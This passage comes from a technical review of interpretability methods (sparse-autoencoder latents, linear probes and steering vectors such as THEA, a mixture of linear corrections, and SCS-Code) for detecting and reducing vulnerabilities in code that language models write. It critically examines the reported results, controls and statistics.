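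When THEA can't remove enough of a weakness, the researchers propose warning the user with the same internal signal, which they say reliably detects when the vulnerability occurs. In such cases, a representation can predict a vulnerability even though modifying the representation does little to prevent the vulnerability. Templeton and colleagues' attribution results for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest the same.

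A warning's usefulness depends on false alarms as well as missed vulnerabilities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, and the signal catches 90% of them but also fires on 10% of the secure ones. The user gets 90 correct warnings and 90 false ones. If only 20 of the programs are vulnerable, the user gets 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones. "Reliably" could describe the signal in either case, so an evaluation of a warning system needs to report its false-alarm rate on ordinary programs.

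A warning could also combine several latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) trained random forests (classifiers made of many decision trees) on SAE features to identify buggy Java functions. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* instead trained one linear probe per model on vulnerable and fixed Python functions, then tested it on real disclosed vulnerabilities of types not in its training data. Such a probe can classify code written by a different model, so it could issue warnings even when that model is closed.

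### Whether the repaired code still works

El Husseini and colleagues say they confirmed experimentally that THEA neither degrades the model's performance nor introduces new security risks. The abstract gives no figures for either result, so it's hard to judge how demanding the checks were.

THEA intervenes only when the model uses a targeted representation, so some performance tests are too easy to pass. If the representation never becomes active on history questions, a history benchmark will show no damage even if the intervention breaks database code. A more informative test checks whether the programs that THEA altered still work. SVEN lost most of its advantage under that kind of test, and a similar loss would leave little of a 15% improvement.

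New weaknesses are just as easy to miss. A model steered away from `strcpy` might write its own copying loop that runs one step too far, and one steered away from concatenating strings into a query might write its own filter that misses some dangerous characters. A detector that checks only for the original weakness would pass both programs. To support the claim that an intervention adds no new risks, researchers need to scan the altered programs for all weakness types and, ideally, attack them.

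### What models may have learned

El Husseini and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that models write vulnerable code because "they explicitly learn vulnerability patterns and actively use them during inference". Showing that models use these patterns, and have not only learned them, requires an intervention.

THEA's reductions are evidence that the model uses the suppressed representations, since suppressing them reduced vulnerabilities. The strength of this evidence depends on the controls, such as disturbing randomly chosen representations by the same amount. Another useful control would be to suppress representations of what the code does, such as the general SQL latent in the example above. If that reduced SQL injection equally well, the result would show only that models use their knowledge of databases when writing database code, which is not in dispute.

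Separating a flaw from the code around it has also been difficult elsewhere in vulnerability research. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) examines whether fine-tuned models learn the "root cause" of a vulnerability (the flaw itself) or a "functional pattern" (the general purpose of the code). A model that has seen many vulnerable login functions may come to treat login functions as vulnerable. A researcher choosing latents to suppress could make the same mistake.

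### What code does and whether it is safe

In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) compared how well models represent the type of a vulnerability with how well they represent whether a program is vulnerable at all. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. Their main data set has 1,618 pairs of C programs, each showing the code before and after a real security fix. They also used 423 pairs from the data released with SVEN and 4,101 from the PreciseBugs collection.

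For each program, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens and trained linear probes on the averages. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen program from one group above a randomly chosen program from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The probes identified the type of weakness well, with a median AUROC of 0.877 for telling apart vulnerable programs with different CWEs. Scores were lower, between 0.58 and 0.72, for some pairs of similar memory errors. The probes were much worse at separating vulnerable programs from secure ones, where the best AUROC was 0.648. A small neural network used in place of the linear probe did no better, with peaks between 0.635 and 0.644.

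Telling types of vulnerability apart is easier than telling a vulnerable program from its fixed version. A program with an SQL injection contains database code and one with a buffer overflow handles memory, so a probe can distinguish them without detecting either flaw. A vulnerable program and its fixed version do the same thing and share most of their text. Melo and colleagues therefore describe the result on vulnerability types as evidence that models represent what code does. They ran that test only on vulnerable programs. If a probe trained on those programs predicted the same CWE for the fixed versions, that would confirm that it was detecting the code's function and not the mistake.

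Averaging over tokens may also hide information about security. If a fix changes five tokens in a function of 300, most of the averaged tokens are the same in both versions, although the change can also affect the activations of later tokens. The researchers also tried using only the last token, which lowered the AUROC by 0.117. Neither method isolates the tokens where the programmer made the mistake.

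### Ranking two versions of a program

Although the probes could rarely tell whether a single program was safe, Melo and colleagues found a consistent signal when they compared the two programs in a pair. They computed a mean-difference vector, here pointing toward vulnerable code, and scaled it to length one to get a direction d. For each new pair, with activations vᵢ and sᵢ, they then checked whether

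(vᵢ − sᵢ) · d > 0

This was true for 87–88% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

A small example shows how good ranking and poor classification can go together. Suppose four pairs of programs have these positions along d:

| Pair | Secure version | Vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 9 |
| D | 11 | 12 |

The vulnerable version is further along in every pair, so the ranking within pairs is perfect. But the secure version of D is much further along than the vulnerable version of A, because the programs differ in many ways unrelated to the fix. Of the 16 comparisons between a vulnerable program and a secure one, the vulnerable program is further along in only 10, an AUROC of 0.625. No cut-off classifies more than five of the eight programs correctly.

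The direction hardly changed between layers 3 and 23 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993 between layers. At layer 27, the last one tested, the direction was unrelated to those at earlier layers, and the share of correctly ordered pairs fell to 70%. A direction learned from one family of weaknesses ordered pairs from another correctly 83.9% of the time on average, but only 70–75% when injection attacks were involved. Memory errors and information leaks thus seem to share more of the signal with each other than with injection, which gives some reason to treat SQL injection separately.

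This direction may not represent security. Every pair contains code before and after a change, so the direction may partly represent "edited code". Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the two would require similar pairs from other kinds of edits, such as refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Length is another possible confound, as the vulnerable programs were 20% longer on average. Removing the effect of length left the classification scores almost unchanged, at 0.64 to 0.66. However, those scores are for judging single programs, and a consistent difference in length could more easily produce the ranking result.

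### Whether the findings conflict

THEA's results are compatible with the weak classification scores. To prevent an SQL injection, THEA only has to find what makes the model concatenate user input into a query. The model may have learned this as a common way to write queries, since many programs in its training data were written that way, without representing it as insecure. That would still fit El Husseini and colleagues' claim that the model has learned vulnerable patterns and uses them.

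The studies also measured different activity. Melo and colleagues gave models finished C programs without instructions and averaged the activity over each program. THEA acts while a model is responding to a request, at the moment the model uses a particular representation, and El Husseini and colleagues report results by weakness type. A signal that is clear at one token for one type of mistake could easily disappear in an average over a whole function and all types.

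Their claims about detection are harder to reconcile. THEA judges a single program without a patched version to compare it with, and Melo and colleagues' probes did poorly at that task. If THEA's warning signal is reliable, as El Husseini and colleagues claim, the reason must be that they chose the weakness and token more precisely, or that the models and data differ. A direct test would measure the signal on matched vulnerable and secure programs for the same tasks. If it fired equally on both, it would be detecting risky kinds of task instead of vulnerabilities.

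Melo and colleagues' result suggests a less ambitious use that avoids the problem. In code review, a tool could compare each proposed change with the code it replaces and flag changes that move the activations toward the vulnerable side, without having to decide whether either version is safe in itself.

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a much clearer internal signal than the later paper by Melo and colleagues. It reports "precise internal representations" that distinguish vulnerable from secure code more accurately than prompting does. Corina Pasareanu is an author of both papers. Their results differ less than these descriptions suggest, because models often do badly when simply asked whether code is vulnerable, and a modestly accurate probe can do better.

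*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* argues chiefly that models encode security information from the earliest layers but that this information does not affect the computation until the final layer. This does not contradict El Husseini and colleagues if models represent the habit of writing a vulnerable pattern separately from the knowledge that the pattern is dangerous. The habit could be active throughout while the knowledge goes unused until the final layer. Suppressing the habit would then help, but suppressing the knowledge could make the model overlook the flaw, as Claude 3 Sonnet did with the misspelled variable.

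Suppression may also be unsuitable for some weaknesses. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traced how Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, classified 472 samples of C and C++ as vulnerable or safe. It found that the model relied mainly on attention heads that recognize safe coding patterns rather than vulnerable ones. If models treat a missing bounds check as the absence of a safe pattern, there may be no vulnerability latent to suppress, and an intervention would have to strengthen the representation of the check instead. The study examined a model classifying code, so the same may not be true of a model writing it.

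## Directions built for one vulnerability type at a time

When a program's flaw is a missing safeguard, labelled examples have an advantage over a search for vulnerability latents, because half of the examples contain the safeguard. The difference between the two halves gives a direction toward the safeguard, which the model can write. Since 2025, several researchers have built such directions for one weakness at a time, without an SAE. They disagree about how well models recognize insecure code, and about why models so often write it even when they recognize it.

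### A vector against SQL injection in Phi-1.5

In the smallest of these experiments, from September 2025, one person built a vector against SQL injection as a side project. The model was Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters and often completed database functions by concatenating the user's input into the query.

The vector came from 22 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt led Phi-1.5 to write a parameterised query and the other led it to write a concatenated one. Some prompts listed several queries in the desired style, and others used a function's name and description. The experimenter wrote a few by hand, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write more, and threw out those whose completions didn't match their label according to a model judge. The experimenter then subtracted the average last-token activation on the vulnerable prompts from the average on the safe ones, which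 gave a mean-difference vector for each layer from 20 to 23.

These pairs differ in more than the safety of the query. One vulnerable prompt has "insecure" in its function names and includes an instruction to complete "the insecure function", whereas one of the safe prompts is only a list of parameterised queries. The vector may therefore partly represent a request for insecure code, which ordinary users don't make.

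To decide where to steer, the experimenter used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For eight of the pairs, the experimenter ran the safe prompt, saved the residual stream at the last token, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the vulnerable prompt. The experimenter then measured the gap in log-probability between tokens typical of safe queries, such as `?`, and tokens typical of unsafe ones, such as `'` and `+`. Patching changed this gap most in layers 21 to 23.

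This test favours late layers whatever the model is doing. Phi-1.5 has 24 layers, numbered from 0, so only the output step follows layer 23. Suppose the gap is +2 on the safe prompt and −3 on the vulnerable one. Replacing the vulnerable run's whole residual stream after layer 23 with the safe run's must bring the gap to +2, because everything that determines the next token now comes from the safe run. The result shows that the information has reached the last token by then, but not that the late layers compute whether a query is safe.

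A vector added at the last layer also has a very direct effect. If uₜ is the vector that the output step uses to score token t, then, leaving aside a final normalization, steering changes that token's score by

Δscoreₜ = α (uₜ · v)

The vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers others. It can't change how earlier layers interpret the current request, although the model does read each altered token when it writes the next one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that a vector's effect on token scores matters for steering in general. It uses a measure based on the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Across several open models, this measure predicted which layer to steer at, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.92. The paper's proposed explanation is that a direction must give the target token a high weight to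 succeed.

The generated queries are consistent with a vector that mainly favours question marks. In a C# function, the unsteered query ended in `WHERE department = '" + deptName + "'"`. With the layer-23 vector at strength 1, the model wrote `WHERE Department =?`. At strength 2, the query degenerated into a long run of `AND? AND? AND?`. Even at strength 1, the model added a `LIMIT 1`, so the query would return one employee instead of the whole department, and the output broke off before attaching the department's name to the placeholder.

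Reversing the vector made the model's code less secure. The model inserted the name with Python's `format` method even though the function was named `get_user_safe` and its description called for query parameters. The vector left a factorial function intact, and a greeting function still used `format` at strengths of both 1 and −1. These last checks suggest that the vector doesn't suppress string formatting everywhere.

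The main evaluation had 18 function-completion prompts in several programming languages, with one completion per prompt in each condition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 6 of the unsteered completions (33%) as safe and 15 of those steered at layer 23 (83%). The 95% Wilson intervals are about 16% to 56% without steering and 61% to 94% with it, so the effect is probably real on prompts like these, but its size is very uncertain. Layer 23 was also the best of three layers compared on the same prompts, which biases its figure somewhat upward.

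The experiment shows that 44 prompts are enough to change how a small model writes queries in more than one language. It doesn't show whether the new queries work, because the judge was told to ignore syntax errors and nobody ran the programs. It also has no control with a random vector of the same length and no general coding benchmark. Whether a larger model would respond the same way is unknown.

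### Asking a model versus probing it

*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* extends the approach to nine weaknesses at once. Yu, Mangal and colleagues first tested whether models can tell secure code from vulnerable code, using the labelled pairs released with SVEN and Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open coding models from Alibaba. Each prompt described one weakness, gave two vulnerable and two secure examples, and asked a yes-or-no question about whether another program had the weakness. Half the test programs were secure and half were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%.

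The models did no better than that. The versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 51%, 49% and 40%. The 14B model scored low partly because 27% of its replies were unusable; about 55% of its usable replies were right.

A model that gives nearly every program the same answer can still have an average near 50%. The 32B version did well on SQL injection, recognizing 99% of the vulnerable programs and correctly identifying 68% of the secure ones. But for integer overflow (CWE-190) and use after free (CWE-416, in which a program uses memory it has already released), it called every program secure. On out-of-bounds writes, CodeLlama-7B, an older model from Meta, flagged 100% of the vulnerable programs but correctly identified only 2% of the secure ones.

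The researchers then trained a linear probe for each weakness on the activations at the last token, using only 50 to 150 programs per weakness. On the three smaller models, the probes averaged 69%, 79% and 82% with the same examples in the prompt, and 66%, 68% and 75% without them. Small neural networks did no better than linear probes.

These averages come from few programs. Every accuracy reported for a single weakness is a multiple of 10 percentage points, which suggests ten test programs per weakness, or about 90 in total. The 14B model's perfect score on SQL injection would then be ten out of ten. Probes did better on the mostly Python weaknesses, such as SQL injection and command injection, than on memory errors in C, and this general pattern is more believable than any single score. The 14B model's probes scored only 60% on out-of-bounds reads and null-pointer errors.

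Melo and colleagues' probes did much worse at telling vulnerable programs from their fixed versions. The team trained the probes on all weakness types together, averaged over tokens, and gave the model no examples. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Correcting only when a probe fires

During generation, the researchers use the probes as switches. At each new token, every probe classifies the current activation s. If the probe for weakness j classifies it as vulnerable, the method adds that weakness's correction vector Δⱼ:

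s ← s + α(t) Δⱼ

If no probe fires, the activation stays as it was. If two fire, the method adds both corrections.

The factor α(t) shrinks exponentially with t, the number of tokens the model has written in its answer. The researchers added this decay because repeated corrections accumulate and eventually make the text less meaningful. The decay also leaves later code with less protection. If α(t) were e^(−0.01t), for example, a query at token 300 would receive about 5% of the correction applied at the start.

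Yu and colleagues compared four ways to obtain the correction vectors. The first is the mean difference. The second uses the vector perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, which is the shortest way across it. The third does the same after reducing the activations to 50 to 100 components with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the dimensions along which the data vary most. The fourth trains a small network for each weakness that takes in the current activation and outputs a correction, so the vector changes from token to token. These networks learned from the lines that programmers changed to fix each vulnerability.

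In the PCA version, when the researchers converted the boundary vector back to the original number of dimensions in the most obvious way, the share of secure programs fell from 76.8% to 6.3%, and the model failed most ordinary coding problems. They conclude that the activation space is "elaborate". A simpler explanation is that their formula for undoing PCA adds back the data set's average activation, which makes sense for an activation but not for a difference between two activations. A slightly different conversion raised the share of secure programs to 82.9%.

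The switches help preserve working code. Using the 7B model and the boundary vector, the researchers removed each safeguard in turn and measured functional correctness on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems.

| 7B model | Secure programs | HumanEval solved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Corrections always on | 81.7% | 77.0% |
| No decay | 85.8% | 69.6% |

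The method leaves harmless code alone only if the probes rarely flag it by mistake. The researchers trained and tested each probe on programs related to its own weakness, so an SQL probe's training data included no sorting functions, for example. False alarms can also add up across the nine probes. If each wrongly flagged 21% of secure code, in line with the 7B model's 79% average accuracy, and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 1 − 0.79⁹, or 88%, of secure activations. Errors are rarely independent, so the true share is probably lower, but the study doesn't report how often the corrections fired on secure code. The researchers also trained the probes on complete examples, but during generation the probes classify unfinished programs.

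### What the corrections gained

Yu and colleagues report that their method raised security by 8.9 percentage points on the 7B model and HumanEval by 2.1. The two figures come from different versions. The trained network achieved the security gain, with a HumanEval gain of 1.3, and the boundary vectors achieved the HumanEval gain, with a security gain of 7.5. In the full results, each cell gives the percentage of secure programs followed by the percentage of HumanEval problems solved:

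| | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 83.8 / 70.2 | 76.8 / 79.9 | 87.8 / 78.9 |
| SVEN | not reported | 65.0 / 75.3 | 69.7 / 75.0 |
| Mean difference | 84.7 / 73.9 | 84.0 / 81.4 | 88.5 / 80.2 |
| Boundary vector | 83.3 / 74.5 | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.5 / 78.9 |
| Boundary vector with PCA | 85.0 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 82.0 | 88.3 / 78.3 |
| Trained network | 84.9 / 70.8 | 85.7 / 81.2 | 88.0 / 82.0 |

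The large gains are all on the 7B model, which started with the lowest security. On the other two, the best version added about one point, and the boundary vector made security slightly worse. The method also beats SVEN easily, but SVEN was a weak baseline here because it left both models less secure than they were with no defence.

The study scored security with CodeQL and counted a program as secure only if CodeQL found none of the main weaknesses in it. This is stricter than checking for one weakness at a time and would catch at least some cases in which steering replaced one flaw with another. HumanEval uses different tasks from the security test, so it could miss damage to the programs that steering altered, as a general benchmark could for THEA. The study reports no joint measure such as secure-pass@1.

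The researchers suggest that functional correctness improved because buggy code is also more likely to be vulnerable, so steering away from vulnerable code also reduces bugs. That's plausible, though the 2.1-point gain is only three or four HumanEval problems.

The researchers also tried to make code less secure by subtracting the sum of all the corrections at every token. With the boundary vector on the 7B model, security instead rose from 76.8% to 80.4%. They suspect that the vectors partly cancel when summed. For instance, corrections of (1, 2) and (1, −2) add up to (2, 0), so the second components cancel.

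Cancellation could explain why an effect is weak, but not why it has the wrong sign. Adding the boundary corrections at every token with the *positive* sign also raised security, to 81.7%. If steering in either direction produces more programs that CodeQL counts as secure, some of the gain may come from disturbing the model in general, or from chance. The study doesn't include a random vector of the same length, which would help separate these explanations. The mean-difference vectors behaved more as expected. Reversing them lowered security on all three models, though by only about one point on two of them.

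### Moving the vectors to another model

Building vectors for each model takes labelled data and training, so reusing them would save work. The researchers took the boundary vectors from Qwen2.5-Coder and added them to Qwen2.5-Instruct, the general-purpose version of the same size. The coding models were made by further training the same base models, so a direction might well represent the same thing in both.

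| Qwen2.5-Instruct | Secure programs, before and after | HumanEval, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 75.3% → 78.0% | 54.0% → 54.7% |
| 7B | 76.8% → 77.1% | 69.6% → 65.8% |
| 14B | 63.6% → 58.2% | 74.5% → 72.7% |

Only the smallest model clearly benefited. The 7B model became no more secure and lost nearly four points on HumanEval, and the 14B model got worse on both security and HumanEval. The paper's introduction says the vectors often transfer, which overstates these results. Transfer between unrelated models is harder, since their residual streams may have different sizes and their directions need not align.

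### Surgical Repair and the final layer

*Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (Sandoval, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, April 2026) makes the stronger claim that steering is needed because the same models that write insecure code correctly identify and explain the vulnerability when asked about it. The researchers call this difference the Format-Reliability Gap.

Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, a post about the paper, traces the cause of insecure code to the final layer. By this account, the security signal is present from the early layers but goes unused, and at the final layer the pressure to produce fluent code in the expected format outweighs it.

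The researchers' fix uses a separate vector for each vulnerability type to strengthen the security signal at the point where it is overridden. They build each vector from paired instructions, one to implement something securely and one to implement it insecurely. Such a vector may capture what changes in the model when someone asks it to be careful. That would fit the diagnosis that the model already has security knowledge but fails to use it.

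The vectors reduced insecure generation by up to 74% across six vulnerability types and five models from three architecture families. That figure is the best result from as many as 30 combinations of model and vulnerability type, so the typical reduction could be far smaller. Sandoval says that steering preserves general code quality, but that does not show whether the programs it altered still work.

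The success of the repair does not establish the diagnosis, because a vector at the last layer acts almost directly on the next token's scores and can change the output wherever the problem began. The last layer was also the best place to steer Phi-1.5, which can be explained without a theory of competing signals. One possible control would apply the same analysis to a choice unrelated to security, such as whether a program uses a `for` loop or a `while` loop. If that choice also appeared to be made at the final layer, the result would describe how transformers generally produce tokens, not why their code is insecure.

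Other studies differ on which layers carry the signal. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yan and Yao found that probes worked best at layers 9 to 11 for four weaknesses and at the final layer for only one, improper certificate validation. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the cues separating vulnerable from secure code can be spread over many layers and become harder to detect near the output. Their fine-tuning method therefore combines several layers, and on five models it raised the rate of secure and correct programs by an average of 11.9% over strong baselines such as SVEN. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results from the last layer.

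These findings are compatible if the best layer for reading a signal isn't the best one for changing the output, but they make it less likely that a single layer explains insecure code in general. Sandoval says it is still an open question whether the single-layer account holds across architectures and model sizes.

### Whether models recognize what they write

The near-chance scores of Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama seem to conflict with the claim that models identify vulnerabilities when asked. However, the models and programs differ, and a short function with an obvious SQL injection is much easier to judge than real C code before and after a security fix. A convincing test of knowledge also has to include secure programs for the same tasks, because a model shown only its own insecure programs can get a perfect score by calling everything vulnerable. Without secure programs in the test, CodeLlama-7B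 would have appeared very good at identifying out-of-bounds writes.

Better evidence for the gap comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *SecReason* (2026) examined 187 runs in which models produced insecure code despite a prompt that stressed security. In 72% of them, the model's own reasoning had identified the potential vulnerability in the code it was writing. The figure covers only runs that produced insecure code, so it doesn't show how often identifying a vulnerability leads a model to avoid it.

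*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, describes the same problem as a "knowledge–actuation gap" between recognizing a secure practice and carrying it out. It measures the gap at 47.9 percentage points on CWEval, a benchmark of individual coding tasks, and 72.9 on the web backends of BaxBench. The larger gap on whole applications is hard to explain with the single-layer account. According to the survey, results on whole applications also depend on how well a model can build software, so security reminders aren't enough. A vector that makes the right token more likely can't add an access check that the model never planned.

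The paper's abstract concludes that insecure code generation is "an interpretability problem, not a training artifact". This contrast is weak, because if expected formats do outweigh security at the final layer, the model learned that balance in training, and different training could presumably change it. The steering results support the narrower claim that, for some weaknesses, a model can write the safe version without learning anything new.

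### One direction and many weaknesses

A direction for a single vulnerability type is easy to build and check. A few dozen prompts or a hundred or so programs may be enough, and the secure and vulnerable examples can differ in a fairly specific way. The researcher can choose a layer and a steering strength that suit SQL injection without considering buffer overflows. A probe for the same vulnerability can keep the correction off most of the time, and when the probe triggers, the user also knows which vulnerability to look for.

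Real programs rarely contain only the weakness being targeted. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found 995 vulnerabilities in code from prompts that each targeted a particular CWE. The most common was CWE-200, the exposure of sensitive information, which appeared in code from prompts aimed at CWE-502, the unsafe loading of stored objects. A vector against CWE-502 could prevent all unsafe loading on those prompts and still leave sensitive information exposed.

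Each additional weakness needs its own labelled examples and its own probe, and running every probe at every token slows generation. The vectors also protect only against the types they were built for. Even a vector built for one type can fail. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026), which studies cryptographic code and re-tests the *Surgical Repair* recipe, found that Llama did worse with one direction fitted to a single kind of mistake than with no steering.

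Adding the vectors together can make the correction too strong. The sum of nine vectors of length 1 has length 3 if they are at right angles to each other, and length 9 if they all point the same way. A strength that suits one vector may therefore be far too high for the sum. In Phi-1.5, doubling one vector was enough to ruin the code. Opposed vectors weaken each other instead. Switching corrections on separately reduces both risks, except when a program contains several weaknesses at once. Sandoval also lists this among his open questions.

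The vectors probably overlap, since Melo and colleagues' directions usually carried over from one family of weaknesses to another. If vectors for different weaknesses share a component, adding the vectors includes that component once for each one, and building them separately means relearning it from each small set of examples.

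## One general security direction: SCS-Code

If vectors for separate weaknesses share a component, a single vector for secure code might have much of their combined effect. Wendlinger and colleagues, at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security, presented such a vector at the 2026 European Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their method, SCS-Code (Secure Concept Steering for CodeLLMs), adds the same vector at every token, whatever the programming language or weakness. They tested it on six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They also claim that models are often "aware" of a vulnerability as they write it, which is harder to establish than the effect of steering.

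### A choice between two programs

To find the direction, the researchers gave a model two programs for the same task, labelled (A) and (B), and asked which one it chose. One pair of programs lists a folder that the user names. The lines that matter are, in simplified form:

```python
subprocess.run(["ls", user_input])
os.system("ls " + user_input)
```

The first line passes the input to the `ls` command as a single argument. The second passes the whole string to the system's command shell, so a user who types `; rm notes.txt` can delete a file. The prompt doesn't mention security.

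The researchers appended (A) to the prompt and recorded the residual stream at that answer, then did the same with (B). The model didn't have to choose well, because they supplied both answers. For N pairs, the vector at layer l is

v = (1/N) Σ [aₗ(x, secure answer) − aₗ(x, insecure answer)]

where x is the prompt containing both programs. Reading the activations at the answer puts the whole contrast into one place. Otherwise the researchers would have had to decide which token of each program to read.

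The secure program was (A) in about half the prompts and (B) in the rest, so that the effect of the letters would cancel in the average. Suppose the first number in a toy activation is 3 for A and −3 for B, and the second is 1 if the letter belongs to the secure program and −1 if it doesn't. When A is secure, the secure activation minus the insecure one is (3, 1) − (−3, −1) = (6, 2). When B is secure, it is (−3, 1) − (3, −1) = (−6, 2). The average is (0, 2), which doesn't depend on the letter. If A had always been secure, the vector would have been (6, 2), which points mostly toward "A".

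In Llama-3.1-8B, secure and insecure answers separated clearly at layer 15 along the second principal component, the second-largest axis of variation. The first component reflected the answer letter. So by the time the model has read both programs, it represents something that distinguishes the secure one. Comparing two programs is easier than judging one in isolation, just as Melo and colleagues' direction could rank two versions of a program far better than probes could classify a single program.

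### Fifty samples and several languages

The pairs came from the CyberNative dataset, a synthetic collection with more than 400 pairs of vulnerable and corrected programs for each language studied. A vector built from about 50 samples was around 99% aligned with the one from the full set. Wendlinger and colleagues therefore used a vector from only 50 Python samples in all their benchmark experiments.

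Given this convergence, more samples of the same kind would change the vector little, though samples of another kind might change it a lot. At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the CyberNative vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with a vector built from the training data of SafeCoder, a fine-tuning defence. This is an angle of about 55 degrees, compared with 8 degrees for a cosine of 0.99. The two vectors clearly share something, since unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine near zero. But the researchers call the effect of the data set negligible, which seems too strong for Llama. That description fits StarCoder2 better, where vectors from three data sets had cosines of 0.92 to 0.95.

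They also built vectors from C++ and Java programs, and one for functional correctness from working programs into which they had introduced subtle bugs. The table gives cosine similarities at layer 15:

| Model | Security, Python and C++ | Security, Python and Java | Security and correctness, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
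| CodeLlama | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The last column shows that the security and correctness vectors are nearly at right angles in the two Llama models. This helps rule out the possibility that the choice task produced a direction for "the better program", with security as only one way to be better, because the two vectors should then be similar. That possibility is harder to dismiss for DeepSeek-Coder.

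Java fits less well, and the researchers suspect that program length is the reason. The secure and insecure Java programs differed by 159 characters on average, so the Java vector may include a component for length.

### What a model registers while writing

To support the claim about awareness, Wendlinger and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the security vector and the layer-15 activation at each token of a program. A positive value means the activation leans toward "secure", and a negative value means it leans toward "insecure". They illustrate this with two password-hashing functions, one secure and one that uses MD5, an old hash function that is too fast to protect passwords from guessing. The three tokens with the highest similarity were all in the secure function, while tokens in the MD5 version had strongly negative values.

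The researchers conclude that models are "often" aware of flaws during generation, but they give no rate, and one pair of functions isn't enough to estimate one. They would need to measure, over many programs, how often the similarity falls at vulnerable lines and how often it falls just as far in secure code. The same figures would be needed for the warning system they envisage but did not build, which would raise an alarm when the similarity drops below a threshold.

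Timing is also a problem, because at the token `md5` the model has already received `md5` as input. A negative value there could mean that the model detected the weak hash only after writing it. To show that a model detects a mistake before making it, an experimenter would have to read the activation one token earlier, while a better hash function was still possible.

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, looked at an even earlier point, the last token of the prompt. They made small random changes to coding prompts, such as replacing one character, and tested whether the resulting programs worked and were secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model leave out a check against path traversal. They then trained probes to predict the outcome from the prompt's activations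 alone, using only combinations of model, language and weakness in which at least 10% of the changes had flipped the outcome.

The probes partly succeeded, with an average AUROC of 0.753 for weaknesses in which the model fails to validate or clean input, and 0.674 for weaknesses that come from one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. MD5, the example Wendlinger and colleagues use to illustrate awareness, belongs to the second group, which is harder to predict in advance.

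Even accurately predicting insecure code from a model's activations wouldn't establish that the model is aware the code is insecure. The activations could simply indicate that the program will call `md5`, whether or not the model represents MD5 as insecure. The security vector is better suited to testing for awareness because it comes from a contrast between secure and insecure programs. Applying it to activations from just before each choice, over many programs, would combine the strengths of the two studies.

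### Telling kinds of weakness apart

Wendlinger and colleagues also asked whether a model represents different weaknesses differently. They used only the insecure programs, without the question and answers, and read the activation at each program's last token. They sorted the programs into four groups of at least 50 each: unsafe use of `eval` (a function that runs text as code), unsafe loading of stored objects, memory errors, and poor input validation. When they reduced the activations to two dimensions and plotted them, the groups formed visible, partly overlapping clusters.

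A linear classifier trained on the two-dimensional data from Llama 3.1 identified these subconcepts best at layer 14, with an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines how many members of a group a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and 1 is perfect. The score was only 0.47 at layer 20 and 0.46 at layer 25, barely above the 0.41 at layer 1. These results conflict with the researchers' statement that the subconcepts emerge around layers 20 to 25, later than the general security concept. By this measure, the subconcepts are clearest at the same depth as the general concept.

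Reducing 4,096 dimensions to two discards a lot of information, so the model may well separate the groups better than 0.72 suggests. But all the programs were insecure, so they may have clustered by kind of task rather than kind of mistake, as in Melo and colleagues' test of vulnerability types.

### Choosing a layer

To choose which layer to steer, the researchers reused the choice task. They added or subtracted each layer's vector at that layer and counted how often the model's answer changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed a large share of answers at layers 13 to 15 and hardly any in early or late layers. They chose layer 12 or 13 for most models and layer 15 for StarCoder2.

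The weak effect in early layers fits another of their observations, that vectors for quite different concepts, such as refusal and hallucination, resemble each other there. The weak effect in late layers may come from the task. A fixed vector at the last layer changes the score of "A" by about the same amount on every prompt, but "A" is the secure answer only half the time, so the vector can't consistently favour the secure program. When the vector is added at layer 14, later layers can still match the secure program to its letter.

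The sweep therefore doesn't contradict the last-layer steering of Phi-1.5, where the target was a fixed token such as `?`. The researchers picked the layer using multiple-choice answers, so another layer might work better for writing code.

### Steering every token

During generation, SCS-Code adds αv at the chosen layer to the activations of every token, both in the prompt and in the generated text. The model computes the remaining layers from the altered activations to pick each new token. Altering the prompt's tokens matters because attention heads in later layers copy information from them, so the addition affects each new token both directly and through the context.

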